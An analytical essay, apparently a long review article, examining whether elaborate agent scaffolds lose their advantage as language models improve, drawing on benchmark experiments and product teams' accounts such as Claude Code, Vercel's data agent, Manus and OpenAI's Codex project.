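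The SWE-bench Pro results fit the weak claim, that the gain from any fixed scaffold shrinks as models improve. OpenCode added 6.00 percentage points to the score of Qwen3-Max, the weakest Qwen model, and 2.67 points to that of Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode barely helped DeepSeek-R1, helped the middle models more, and added almost nothing for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest, which scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Leaderboard results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet show the same trend as the Qwen series.

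These differences are small. In the random sample of 300 tasks, the Qwen gap fell from 18 tasks to 8, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 103 tasks in one scaffold and 101 in the other. If the two scaffolds give different results on one task in ten, each gap has a standard error of about √30, or 5.5 tasks, and the change between two gaps has one of about √60, or 8 tasks. A fall of 10 tasks is therefore suggestive at best, although the evidence is somewhat stronger because the gap narrowed fairly smoothly across the five Qwen models.

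Whether OpenCode cost more than mini-SWE-agent depended on the model. With Qwen3.7-Max, it sent the model about twice as much text per task and scored 2.67 points higher. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it sent 37% less text and got practically the same score. A team that pays per token might therefore keep the elaborate scaffold for DeepSeek-V4-Pro even though E − M is close to zero.

On ProgramBench and GitTaskBench the trend was the opposite. OpenCode gave weaker models no consistent advantage on ProgramBench, and only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reliably did better with it. Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 8.80 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.34 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On GitTaskBench the gain began with Qwen3.6-Max among the Qwen models and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the DeepSeek models.

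One pattern could explain the results on all three benchmarks. A very weak model can't use an elaborate scaffold, a somewhat better one can, and a strong one no longer needs it, so E − M rises and then falls as models improve. The DeepSeek results on SWE-bench Pro follow this pattern. On harder work, E − M would peak with stronger models, and today's best open models may not have reached that peak. If so, OpenCode's advantage on ProgramBench should shrink within a few generations of models. But the pattern also fits Rajasekaran's view that useful scaffolding moves to harder work instead of shrinking.

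### Which components helped

The researchers then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and tested each version with the strongest model from each family on all 200 ProgramBench tasks.

| Change in ProgramBench score (points) | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent alone (score) | 42.88 | 45.14 |
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
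| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode instead | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Claude Code instead | +9.45 | +7.62 |

A to-do list that the model could update gave small gains with both models. A library of written procedures that the model could load on demand helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro more than Qwen3.7-Max.

The general subagents followed the stages of a software project, with separate runs for requirements, architecture, code, tests and repairs, much like MetaGPT. They lowered the scores of both models. The task-specific subagents studied how the original program behaved, compared its output with the new program's, and reviewed the work before submission. They gave the largest gain of any single component, about 80% of the total for Qwen3.7-Max.

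The subagents that worked best were those whose designers had thought hardest about ProgramBench, which fits poorly with a simple reading of the bitter lesson. Sutton expects this kind of built-in knowledge to help at first and lose out later.

The logs suggest that the scaffold's components help the model judge how long to study the original program before writing its own. In mini-SWE-agent without them, the model tends to study the original far too much or far too little. When it had to rebuild jq, a tool for processing data files, it ran 133 experiments on the original and its program passed only 25% of the tests. With all the components, it ran 43 experiments and passed 68%. When it had to rebuild the calendar program calcurse, it ran three experiments without the components and passed 62%, and ran 45 with them and passed 75%. The experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that training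 can instil habits of this kind.

Compression did badly here, although Anthropic found that it helped newer models more on BrowseComp. The researchers attribute this to ProgramBench agents needing detailed requirements from early in the job, which compression can lose. But the step that summarises old messages probably ran rarely, because without compression the average request contained about 38,000 tokens with Qwen3.7-Max and 71,000 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, far below the 350,000-token budget for the history. The same component also moves long outputs into files and leaves the model a short preview, which may have hurt performance more. The runs also became 41% and 62% shorter, so the models may have stopped too soon. A different compression design could give a different result.

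These tests can't show whether each component becomes less useful over time, because the researchers ran them only on the strongest model in each family.

### Why the shrinking gap could mislead

All ten models ran with their thinking mode off, though most people who use strong models for this work would leave it on. A model that can't plan in its own reasoning has more to gain from a planner or a reviewing subagent, so the ProgramBench gains may overstate what a scaffold adds in ordinary use. They could also understate it if thinking helps a model manage complicated tools. Brown's forecast was about reasoning models, so the experiment doesn't test it directly.

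The researchers also cut ProgramBench's limit from 1,000 steps to 300 to save money. The lower limit favors scaffolds that do more in each step, an advantage that might disappear if runs could go longer. mini-SWE-agent usually makes about one tool call per step, while OpenCode often makes two. The average run in mini-SWE-agent took 104 steps with Qwen3.7-Max and 142 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the limit can only have affected the longer runs.

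The researchers also raise the possibility that the gap shrank on SWE-bench Pro because developers trained their models specifically to repair reported bugs, a task that has attracted attention for years. ProgramBench and GitTaskBench are newer. If that is why the gap shrank only on SWE-bench Pro, the effort moved from building scaffolds to building training tasks.

Faulty tests could also shrink the measured gap. If a benchmark's tests reject every correct solution to a tenth of its tasks, no scaffold can pass those tasks, so the measured E − M is 10% smaller than the true one. Strong models reach the lowered maximum score first. Anyone relying on a gap as small as 2.67 or 0.6 points needs to know how many of the benchmark's tasks have valid tests.

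### Scaffolds revised for each model

*Beyond the Model* ran every model in the same scaffold, OpenCode, but the middle claim, that scaffolds as a class matter less, concerns the best scaffold for each model (E*). The Darwin Agent Team's *HarnessX* (2026) comes closer to testing that claim because it revises the scaffold separately for each model.

The team began with an ordinary scaffold built from published prompts and tools for each benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the records of a model's attempts, proposed changes to the prompts, tools or control code, and kept those that passed an automatic check, for up to 15 rounds. The models doing the tasks were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each model got two tries at a task and passed if either succeeded.

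The team reports that the weakest model gained most, which is partly true when gains are measured in points. The table shows the gain at the best round and, in brackets, the share of the model's original failures that this gain removed.

| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated chores) | +11.2 (68%) | +20.9 (90%) | +44.0 (94%) |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | +16.0 (40%) | +18.0 (40%) | +13.0 (20%) |
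| GAIA (questions for assistants) | +9.7 (37%) | 0.0 (0%) | +17.1 (21%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | +10.9 (46%) | +18.2 (33%) | +18.2 (24%) |
| τ³-Bench (conversations under set rules) | +5.4 (52%) | +14.5 (61%) | +1.1 (17%) |

Qwen3.5-9B gained the most points on ALFWorld and GAIA, tied with GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, and gained the least on the other two. Its τ³-Bench score was already 93.5%, so it had little room to improve there. On four of the five benchmarks, however, revising the scaffold removed a larger share of Sonnet's failures than of Qwen's. A model that starts at 84% can gain at most 16 points, so a strong model's gain in points is bound to look small. Points matter more for choosing a model for a fixed job, while the share of failures removed matters more for finding out whether good models still have weaknesses that a scaffold can fix.

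The gains are also overstated, because the team scored each scaffold on the same tasks it had used to revise it, reported the best round, and ran no test on new tasks. Scores also sometimes fell after the best round. GPT-5.4's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 45.5% to 63.6% by the third round, then fell to 50.9% by the fifth. On GAIA, its score with a single scaffold fell from 73.8% to 49.5% because changes that fixed some questions broke others. It reached 87.4% when the team let different groups of questions have different scaffolds.

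Another result is consistent with the bitter lesson. The system that revises the scaffolds is itself an elaborate scaffold, with separate stages that summarise the records, plan changes, write them and criticise them. When the team replaced all four stages with a single Claude Code session, GPT-5.4's GAIA score was 86.4% instead of 87.4%, a difference within the noise. The four stages did use about 12% fewer tokens than the single session.

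### Models small enough for a laptop

For the smallest models, the scaffold can determine whether the model produces anything at all. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, ran models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five scaffolds on 18 office-style tasks, such as searching a set of records and writing a report. A program scored only the files left at the end, not the model's claims about what it had done. Wang and Huang built one of the five scaffolds, Mingbird.

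| Model size (billion parameters) | Mingbird | Pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.9 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 3.7 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| 4.7 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

Whether the elaborate scaffold's advantage shrinks with larger models depends on which scaffold it is compared with. Between the smallest and the largest model, Mingbird's lead over mini-SWE-agent grew from 0.65 to 0.82, while its lead over the best of the other four scaffolds fell from 0.48 to 0.08. These two comparisons would support opposite conclusions about the bitter lesson.

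mini-SWE-agent did badly because it requires a command in a fixed format in every reply, and most of these models couldn't keep to it. At 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters, at least 15 of its 18 runs ended with a format error. The 3.7-billion-parameter model, which comes from a different family, had no such trouble. Pi is also a small scaffold, with four tools, but it receives commands through the model's built-in way of calling tools, and it nearly caught up with Mingbird. A scaffold can therefore be minimal in its code and still demand a skill that the model lacks. In experiments with such small models, M partly measures obedience to a format.

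Wang and Huang also note that Mingbird and goose both got perfect scores on eight of the 18 tasks with the largest model, which limits how far apart their scores can be at that size. They conclude that testing four model sizes isn't enough to settle whether scaffolds matter more or less as models grow. Scores also varied a lot between repetitions. With the smallest model, Mingbird scored 0.66, 0.50 and 0.43 on three occasions, though its lead over goose was much more stable when they reran both.

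They had built Mingbird around checks that prevent a model from finishing until the required files exist. Their earlier paper, *Mingbird* (2026), attributed 0.15 of the score to most of these checks. In the later experiment, switching them off lowered the score by 0.08 and 0.12 with the two smallest models and had no measurable effect with the other two. None of the four differences was clearly distinguishable from zero.

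A simpler rule, against repeating the same call, did more. In one task, the smallest model running in Pi tried to list a folder with a command that failed because the folder's name contained a space. It then sent the same command 273 times, until the error messages filled its context window. Mingbird blocks a repeated call and clears the history, and the same model finished the task there. Removing only this rule lowered the average score by 0.41, and on eight tasks the model then produced none of the required files. Larger models rarely need such a rule, and in that sense it is an example of a part that will become unnecessary as models improve. But Gemini CLI, a product built for much stronger models, still has one.

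### Persistence, separate planners and commercial products

A paragraph of instructions can matter as much as a change of model. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave agents working but slow programs and several hours to improve them. They tested four models in three scaffolds on 25 of these tasks. The model Kimi K2.6 scored 0.21 in the Pi scaffold and 0.64 in mini-SWE-agent.

Elaborate code did not explain most of the difference between the scaffolds. Models in the ordinary mini-SWE-agent submitted their work too early, so the researchers gave it a new prompt telling the model to keep optimising instead of submitting the first version that passed. Two weaker models, MiMo-V2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then scored 0.20 and 0.13 higher than in the benchmark's default scaffold, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower. In Pi the order reversed, with GPT-5.4 at 0.50 and the other three models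 between 0.21 and 0.27. Xu and colleagues suggest that persistence lets a model find by trial and error what a better reasoner gets right the first time.

That fits the weak claim, but Kimi K2.6 cost $2.05 per attempt in the persistent scaffold and $0.40 in Pi, so part of the prompt's effect was to make the model use more computation. This may still be consistent with Sutton's argument, because the prompt contains hardly any knowledge about making programs faster and gets the model to search for longer. A model trained on long tasks could easily learn the same persistence, which would make the prompt unnecessary.

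The clearest evidence against the gain from scaffolds shrinking steadily as models improve comes from Starace's *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a preregistered study that compared three scaffolds across five models on the two easier levels of GAIA. Starace predicted that better models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, but the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured scaffold on Level 2. The largest difference between scaffolds for a single model was 28 points, for an Opus model on that level.

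A multi-agent scaffold beat a plain loop on Level 2 for Anthropic's models but not for other companies' models, so the result may reflect how well certain models fit certain scaffolds more than their capability. The study used questions with public answers, and Starace proposes rerunning it on the hidden test set to check for contamination. Five models from several companies are weak evidence of a trend. Still, the prediction was pre-registered, so its failure carries more weight than a pattern noticed afterwards.

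METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, got a very different result with commercial scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares scaffolds by the time horizon a model reaches in each. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's default scaffold, and neither did GPT-5 in Codex. METR uses two scaffolds of its own. One is a simple loop of action and result, and the other, Triframe, consults a separate advisor before every action.

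METR's result supports minimal scaffolds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had spent far more effort on their products than METR had on its loop. But it covers only two models and one kind of test, and much of a product's code is there for the user. On ProgramBench, which requires an agent to rebuild a large program from its behaviour, Claude Code beat mini-SWE-agent by 7.6 and 9.5 points. METR's tasks don't include this kind of work, which may be where the product's extra tools help.

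Wang and Huang's literature review adds two results that are hard to reconcile. One group found differences of up to 44 points between six open scaffolds for the same lightweight coding model. Another tested Claude Code and Codex on software benchmarks and concluded that accuracy depended mostly on the model, while the scaffold changed the cost by a factor of up to 2.6. The first group used weak models and a wide mix of scaffolds, and the second compared two polished products. The weak claim predicts this contrast, but the studies differ in too many ways to test it.

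### Two ARC-AGI-3 scores for one model

The largest gap between scaffolds for a frontier model appeared in September 2026, when ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in one scaffold, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the other, at about $19,000.

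Neither scaffold contains advice about the games, but they differ in what the model remembers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the Standard scaffold carries forward notes that the model chooses to write. If the model works something out and doesn't write it down, it may have to work it out again. The Provider Adapter uses features of OpenAI's service to keep the model's reasoning from one request to the next and to compress the conversation when it gets long.

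TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort. With reasoning effort at none, the model does almost no reasoning for the adapter to preserve, so most of the gain probably came from keeping the conversation itself. On the games that both scaffolds solved, the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

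People on both sides of the scaffold dispute can use this result. An engineer can say that code for managing memory raised the score of the best model OpenAI had released by 37 points. A believer in the bitter lesson can answer that the Standard scaffold held the model back by making it compress its information into notes, whereas mini-SWE-agent keeps the whole conversation. The second reading seems closer to the truth, because the adapter adds no strategy and leaves the model freer to use what it has seen. This doesn't show that scaffolds stop mattering, because OpenAI wrote the compression, which moved the work from the developer's code to OpenAI's servers.

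The effect predates Astra. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the same two features. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solved all six with the features on. Comparing the tripling with Astra's gain can't show whether the effect is shrinking, because three times 62.7% is more than 100%. The headline comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% was more misleading. Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold, so the gap reflects both a better model and a better memory. TNW admits that its first report made this mistake.

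A scaffold written specifically for ARC-AGI-3 can still help a strong model. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, built a general agent on Codex and compared it with a version that organises its records by level and attempt and manages restarts. The specialised version scored higher, even with GPT-5.6 Sol, although it contains no extra rules or solutions.

Rodionov then had the script, rather than the model, send the reset command required after a failed game. That change alone recovered between 34% and 60% of the specialised version's advantage. The general agent's instructions already included this convention, but the model didn't always follow it at the right moment, so this was another missing habit. Separately, he changed the prompt to encourage the agent to stop and report difficulties, so that the script could send it back to work. This raised the ARC-AGI-3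 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points across the four settings he tried. As in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the higher-scoring runs used more tokens, and he can't say how much of the improvement came from the extra computation.

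## Product teams that removed scaffolding or added it

Companies that run agents as products get a new model every few months, and each time they have to decide which parts of the scaffold to keep. Several have published accounts of what they deleted, often citing the bitter lesson. Others say their agents worked only after they added structure.

### Claude Code

Boris Cherny gave the best-known version of the advice in a February 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator (transcript by Versolexis). He said that Anthropic builds for the model of six months from now and told founders to do the same. In his experience, scaffolding can improve performance in a given area by perhaps 10–20%, but the next model then erases the gain. A team can either build the scaffolding and later redo the work, or wait for a new model to bring the improvement. He advised treating any scaffolding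 as "just technical debt". His team keeps a framed copy of Sutton's essay on the wall.

Claude Code began in September 2024 as a small chat program in a terminal, because Cherny was working alone and didn't want to build an interface. The first tool he gave the model was a command line, which he copied from an example in Anthropic's documentation. When he asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet what music he was listening to, it wrote a script that looked up the answer in his music player. The model was still bad at programming, so his colleagues mostly used Claude Code for routine commands and later for writing tests, where mistakes did less damage.

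Claude Code wrote about 10% of Cherny's code when Anthropic released it in February 2025. He says it has written all of his code since Opus 4.5. Claude Code had the terminal and the command line from the start, so better models probably account for most of that rise, although the team was also changing the rest of the product during that time.

Cherny told Y Combinator that no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier. This doesn't show how quickly scaffolding becomes obsolete, because the team also had other reasons to rewrite. Claude writes the code, so a new version takes little work, and many changes are a matter of taste. The small animation that plays while the model works went through perhaps 100 versions, and about 80% of them never shipped.

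Claude Code used to name every file the model read, so that the user could catch a wrong turn. Once better models made wrong turns rare, the team replaced the names with a count of the files. Users complained on GitHub because they still wanted to see what the agent was doing, and the team added a setting that brings the details back.

Sometimes a new model makes only a little of the old text unnecessary. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares Claude Code's instructions before and after the September 2025 release, which Anthropic had adjusted for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The system prompt, which holds the standing instructions the model receives before the user's request, shrank from 188 lines to 169. The tool descriptions shrank from 869 to 851, for a total cut of less than 4%.

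In July 2026, Anthropic removed over 80% of the system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations, according to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). Thariq Shihipar, who wrote the post, gives the rule about code comments as an example. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. That was wrong for some users and for very complex code, but the team accepted this because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to match the style of the surrounding code.

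The team kept some of the missing text but moved it. Instructions on code review and verification are now in separate files that the model opens when it needs them, and instructions on using tools are in the tool descriptions. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that older models still receive the full prompt. Anthropic now has a different system prompt for each model, so it sends its best models less text per request but must maintain more versions.

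"No measurable loss" covers only what Anthropic measured. Wu said the team starts by checking whether Claude fixes the bug and passes the tests, and is still building evaluations for habits that annoy users. She said the team isn't completely confident that a change to the prompt improves the product. An evaluation that only runs the code wouldn't detect bad comments, which the deleted rule was meant to prevent. The result is good evidence that most of the prompt no longer helped Claude solve coding tasks, but weaker evidence that the prompt did harm. However, Shihipar told Willison that removing the examples was extremely helpful because the model was more creative than the examples.

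Anthropic's customers have to make such changes too. Ashley (2026), an analyst, complains in *Anthropic’s 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt* that they rebuild their prompts, memory files and skills (written procedures the model can load) release after release. A month earlier, Anthropic had removed some of the settings that developers used to control the model when it released Claude Sonnet 5. It now supplies a command that helps users trim their instruction files.

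### Lance Martin's research agent

Martin's research agent is a clearer example of assumptions going out of date, because he explains what each part was for. He released the first version in late 2024. One model call turned the user's request into a list of report sections, workers researched and wrote the sections in parallel, and the code joined them. This design assumed that every request divides into sections, that parallel writing is worth it for the speed, and that the model can't be trusted to call tools.

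Within months, models had become much better at calling tools, and developers were adopting MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside software. Martin's agent couldn't use any of this. It also divided every request into sections, whether or not that suited the question.

He then moved to a system of several agents that could use tools and plan their own research, but he still had each subagent write its own section. The reports remained disjointed because the subagents couldn't coordinate while writing. In the third version, the subagents only gather material, and a single final step writes the whole report.

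Better models made only some of the deleted structure obsolete, such as the ban on tool calls, whose original reason had disappeared. Parallel writing was a flaw from the beginning, and a single writer would probably have produced a more coherent report in 2024 too.

The third version scored 43.5 on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark for research reports, which put it in the top ten at the time. Martin gives no scores for the first two versions, so it is unclear how much the deletions contributed. The final design still has a good deal of structure, including subagents and a fixed writing step.

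### Vercel's data agent and Manus's four rebuilds

The web-hosting company Vercel ran a very small direct comparison of two versions of d0, its internal agent that turns employees' questions into SQL database queries. Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* (2025) describes an old version with 17 tools, including ones for finding tables, planning the analysis and checking the query's syntax. The engineers had assumed that the model would get lost in a complicated database and invent table names. The new version has two tools, one that runs commands and one that runs SQL. The model searches the files that describe the company's data, much as a human analyst would.

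| Five test questions | 17 tools | Two tools |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4 | 5 |
| Average time | 274.8 seconds | 77.4 seconds |
| Average tokens | about 102,000 | about 61,000 |

The two versions' success rates differ by one question. The difference in speed is large enough to be believable, but the published figures aren't quite consistent. Vercel reports an average of about 12 steps per question for the old version, and also a failed run that took 100 steps. If that run were among the five, the average would be at least 20.

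Vercel's code samples show Claude Opus 4.5 in both versions, so the improvement can't have come from a new model. But this also means Vercel didn't test its explanation that better models had made the tools a liability. The simple version might have beaten the complicated one a year earlier, with the models available then.

Vercel adds that the change worked only because its data files were already well organised. People had used consistent names and written down clearly what each measure meant and how the tables fit together. The model could read these explanations directly, so Vercel kept them and removed the tools that summarised them.

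The agent company Manus had rebuilt its agent framework four times by July 2025. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) attributes each rebuild to a better way of arranging the text the model reads. It doesn't mention a new model making an old version unnecessary, although developers sometimes cite Manus as another example of that. One technique that came out of the rebuilds is a to-do file that the agent keeps rewriting. A typical task takes about 50 tool calls, and rewriting the file puts the goal back near the end of the text, where the model is less likely to lose track of it. Anthropic's newest models reportedly don't need such a list, so better models may still make this technique unnecessary.

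Ji's clearest example of obsolescence comes from his previous start-up, where he trained his own language models for search and information extraction. GPT-3 and another general model made them "irrelevant overnight". His models also relied on learning, but the ones that replaced them were much larger and more general.

### Deleting one part at a time

Prithvi Rajasekaran, writing for Anthropic, is one of the few engineers to report a failed attempt to remove scaffolding. He first radically cut back his scaffold for building applications, but he couldn't match the original's performance or tell which of the missing parts had mattered. He then removed one component at a time and checked the effect on the result. This led him to drop the stages and keep the planner.

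He thought the scaffold was worth having because of his earlier runs with Opus 4.5, in which he asked for a program that let users make simple video games. A single agent produced something that looked right, but the characters in the game didn't respond to the controls. The full scaffold expanded the same one-sentence request into 16 features and produced a game he could play, but it cost much more.

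The later scaffold, without the stages, ran on Opus 4.6 and built a music program in about four hours for $124. The model worked coherently for over two hours without being told to divide up the job. But the model, the scaffold and the task had all changed since the video-game run, so comparing the two results can't separate their effects. Rajasekaran judged from his experience with both models that Opus 4.6 no longer needed the stages, and he may well be right.

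### Teams that added structure

The most prominent report in the opposite direction is OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, February 2026). It describes a team that built an internal product under the rule that people would write none of the code. Codex wrote all of it, starting from an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later the product had about a million lines of code, several hundred internal users and roughly 1,500 merged pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The team grew from three engineers to seven. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand.

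Progress was slow at the start, which he blames on an "underspecified" environment and not on the model. The team asked what was missing each time Codex failed, and added it:

- The engineers first tried giving Codex one large instruction file, which crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that tells the agent where to find more detailed documents.
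- They divided each area of the product into fixed layers and allowed code to depend on other layers in only one direction. Automatic checks enforce this, and their error messages tell the agent how to fix the fault.
- They gave Codex access to the running application, its logs and its performance data, so that it could reproduce a bug and confirm that a change had fixed it.
- They had been spending every Friday cleaning up poor code. They then put the principles behind the cleaning into the repository and set agents to apply them regularly.

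Lopopolo concludes that the discipline in building software now "shows up more in the scaffolding rather than the code". This conflicts with Cherny's view less than it first appears to. Cherny is mostly talking about code that makes up for a weakness in the model, while much of what OpenAI's team built describes the product and the team's preferences. A better model still wouldn't know which layers the engineers had chosen. The cleaning rules seem more likely to become unnecessary as models improve, since they exist partly because Codex copies bad patterns it finds in the existing code.

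Codex also wrote the automatic checks and the documents once people had decided what was missing, so little of this scaffold is hand-written.

Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, points out in *Harness Engineering - first thoughts* (2026) that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain software. She also finds too little in Lopopolo's account about whether the product does what it should. Lopopolo describes Codex launching the application and recording a video of a working fix, but he doesn't say how many faults reached users. He warns that other teams shouldn't expect the same results without a similar investment, and that nobody knows how such a codebase will hold up over years. No second team used Codex with a minimal setup for comparison, and OpenAI released stronger coding models during the project.

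LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, kept the model fixed while changing the harness. In *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026), GPT-5.2-Codex's score rises from 52.8% to 66.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The gain is equivalent to completing about 12 more tasks.

Most often, the model failed because it wrote a solution, reread it, decided it looked fine and stopped. The team added instructions to plan, build, test and fix. It also added code that intercepts the agent when it tries to finish and reminds it to check its work. Other code lists the folders and installed programs at the start, warns about the time limit, and suggests a different approach after many edits to the same file.

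Trivedy's team found the faults by studying runs on the benchmark and reports no test on other tasks, so some of the changes may help only on these 89. Changing the amount of reasoning also moved the score by nearly as much as the entire improvement. The agent scored 63.6% on the "high" setting but 53.9% on the highest one, because it ran out of time. Trivedy doesn't say which setting produced the original 52.8%, so part of the gain may come from a change of setting.

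He agrees with Cherny about the long run and expects guardrails against blind retries and unchecked work to "dissolve over time", but he recommends them because they help now. LangChain later reported that scaffold changes improved results on tau2-bench, which tests agents in conversations with customers, by 20% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 10% for Claude Opus 4.7. LangChain also ran these tests itself, and a difference between two models from different developers is weak evidence about whether the benefit is shrinking.

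### Who publishes these reports

The published cases can't show how often removing scaffolding succeeds, because a team whose product gets worse after a deletion will usually restore the code and write nothing about it. Rajasekaran mentions his failed attempt to cut scaffolding only in passing, in an article about a scaffold that worked. Reports of added scaffolding have the same bias, since few companies write about months spent on a scaffold that didn't help.

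Most of the reports also promote the publisher's own products. Vercel's simplified agent runs on the company's own sandbox, and LangChain found the faults in its agent with its own monitoring product. Anthropic's *Office Hours* (2026) is a customer story in which Cherny interviews the finance company Ramp, which describes removing scaffolding "over and over". These interests affect which stories companies choose to tell, but they don't make the reports false, and Anthropic published Rajasekaran's defence of scaffolds as well as Cherny's doubts about them.

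Thoughtworks reports that most teams struggle to tell whether a change to the scaffold made their agent better or worse. They count tokens, accepted suggestions or passed tests, because a proper evaluation takes time and money. Thoughtworks suggests collecting 20 or 30 tasks from real work, with a way to score each one, and rerunning them after every meaningful change. It sells consulting to such teams, but the advice is cheap to follow. A team with such a set could also test a new model with and without each part of the scaffold before deleting anything.

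### The risks of building early

Building for a future model means offering a worse product until that model arrives. Cherny accepts this, and warns founders that if they build for today's model, a competitor who built for the next one will overtake them. Claude Code lasted until better models arrived because it was useful for other things while it was bad at programming, and because Anthropic's own engineers were willing to use it.

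Rahul Sengottuvelu, Ramp's chief technology officer, told Anthropic that his team tries to build for three to six months ahead, because a product designed for today's models may be out of date when it ships. He said the product also has to work today, "because otherwise we won't have a business".

The capability may also arrive late, or not in the form a team expected. Suppose a company handles 10,000 support requests a month, and a scaffold that takes a month to build would let its agent solve 1,000 more of them each month. If a new model makes the scaffold unnecessary six months after work on it begins, the company will have used it for five months and solved 5,000 extra requests. If the model takes a year, the total is 11,000. Waiting makes sense only if those requests are worth less than the month of engineering, and a founder who waits for a model that arrives later than expected can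 lose most of a year's benefit.

Even people close to the models can misjudge how long part of a product will last. Cherny said that a year earlier he would have predicted only three more months for the terminal as Claude Code's interface, but it was still in use. He was more confident that users would soon stop needing plan mode, in which the model proposes a plan before it writes any code.

A laboratory has better information than its customers about when models will improve. Wu told Willison that the Claude Code team often meets Anthropic's researchers to discuss what the next generation of models should be able to do. A start-up has to infer this from public trends. The laboratory can also use its other income to fund the wait for better models.

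A small company can take a middle course by building scaffolding that it can change quickly. Ji chose to build Manus on other companies' models partly because his team could then ship improvements in hours, whereas each attempt at training its own model would have taken weeks. He wanted Manus to benefit as models improved, rather than be overtaken by them.

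## How long a scaffold's advantage lasts

Cherny's warning that the next model erases a scaffold's gain doesn't include a date, and a team deciding whether to build a scaffold needs at least a rough one. Let g be the number of percentage points the scaffold adds to the score of today's model (E − M), and let r be the number of points a month that new models gain in a minimal scaffold. The shelf life is then:

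T = g / r

If a scaffold adds 12 points and new models gain 3 points a month, its advantage lasts four months. By then, a newer model in a minimal scaffold should do as well as the older model in the elaborate one.

### Two Claude models in 2025

*Beyond the Model* lists scores from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-repair tasks from real Python projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.80% of them in mini-SWE-agent and 66.40% in OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. Anthropic released Claude 4 Sonnet 87 days (2.86 months) later, and it solved 64.93% in mini-SWE-agent. So:

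- g = 66.40 − 52.80 = 13.60 points
- r = (64.93 − 52.80) / 2.86 = 4.24 points a month
- T = 13.60 / 4.24 = 3.2 months

The leaderboard lists the same two models in two other scaffolds. One is SWE-agent, the larger program that mini-SWE-agent grew out of, and the other is labeled only "Tools".

| Scaffold | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lead over minimal | Shelf life | Claude 4 Sonnet | Lead over minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
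| mini-SWE-agent | 52.80% | | | 64.93% | |
| OpenHands | 66.40% | 13.60 | 3.2 months | 70.40% | 5.47 |
| Tools | 63.20% | 10.40 | 2.5 months | 72.40% | 7.47 |
| SWE-agent | 62.40% | 9.60 | 2.3 months | 69.00% | 4.07 |

A scaffold's lead ends on a model's release date. On the day it came out, Claude 4 Sonnet in the minimal scaffold beat its predecessor in the SWE-agent and Tools scaffolds, but was still about seven tasks behind its predecessor in the OpenHands scaffold. Claude 4 Opus, a larger and more expensive model that Anthropic released the same day, scored 67.60% in the minimal scaffold and overtook the OpenHands result.

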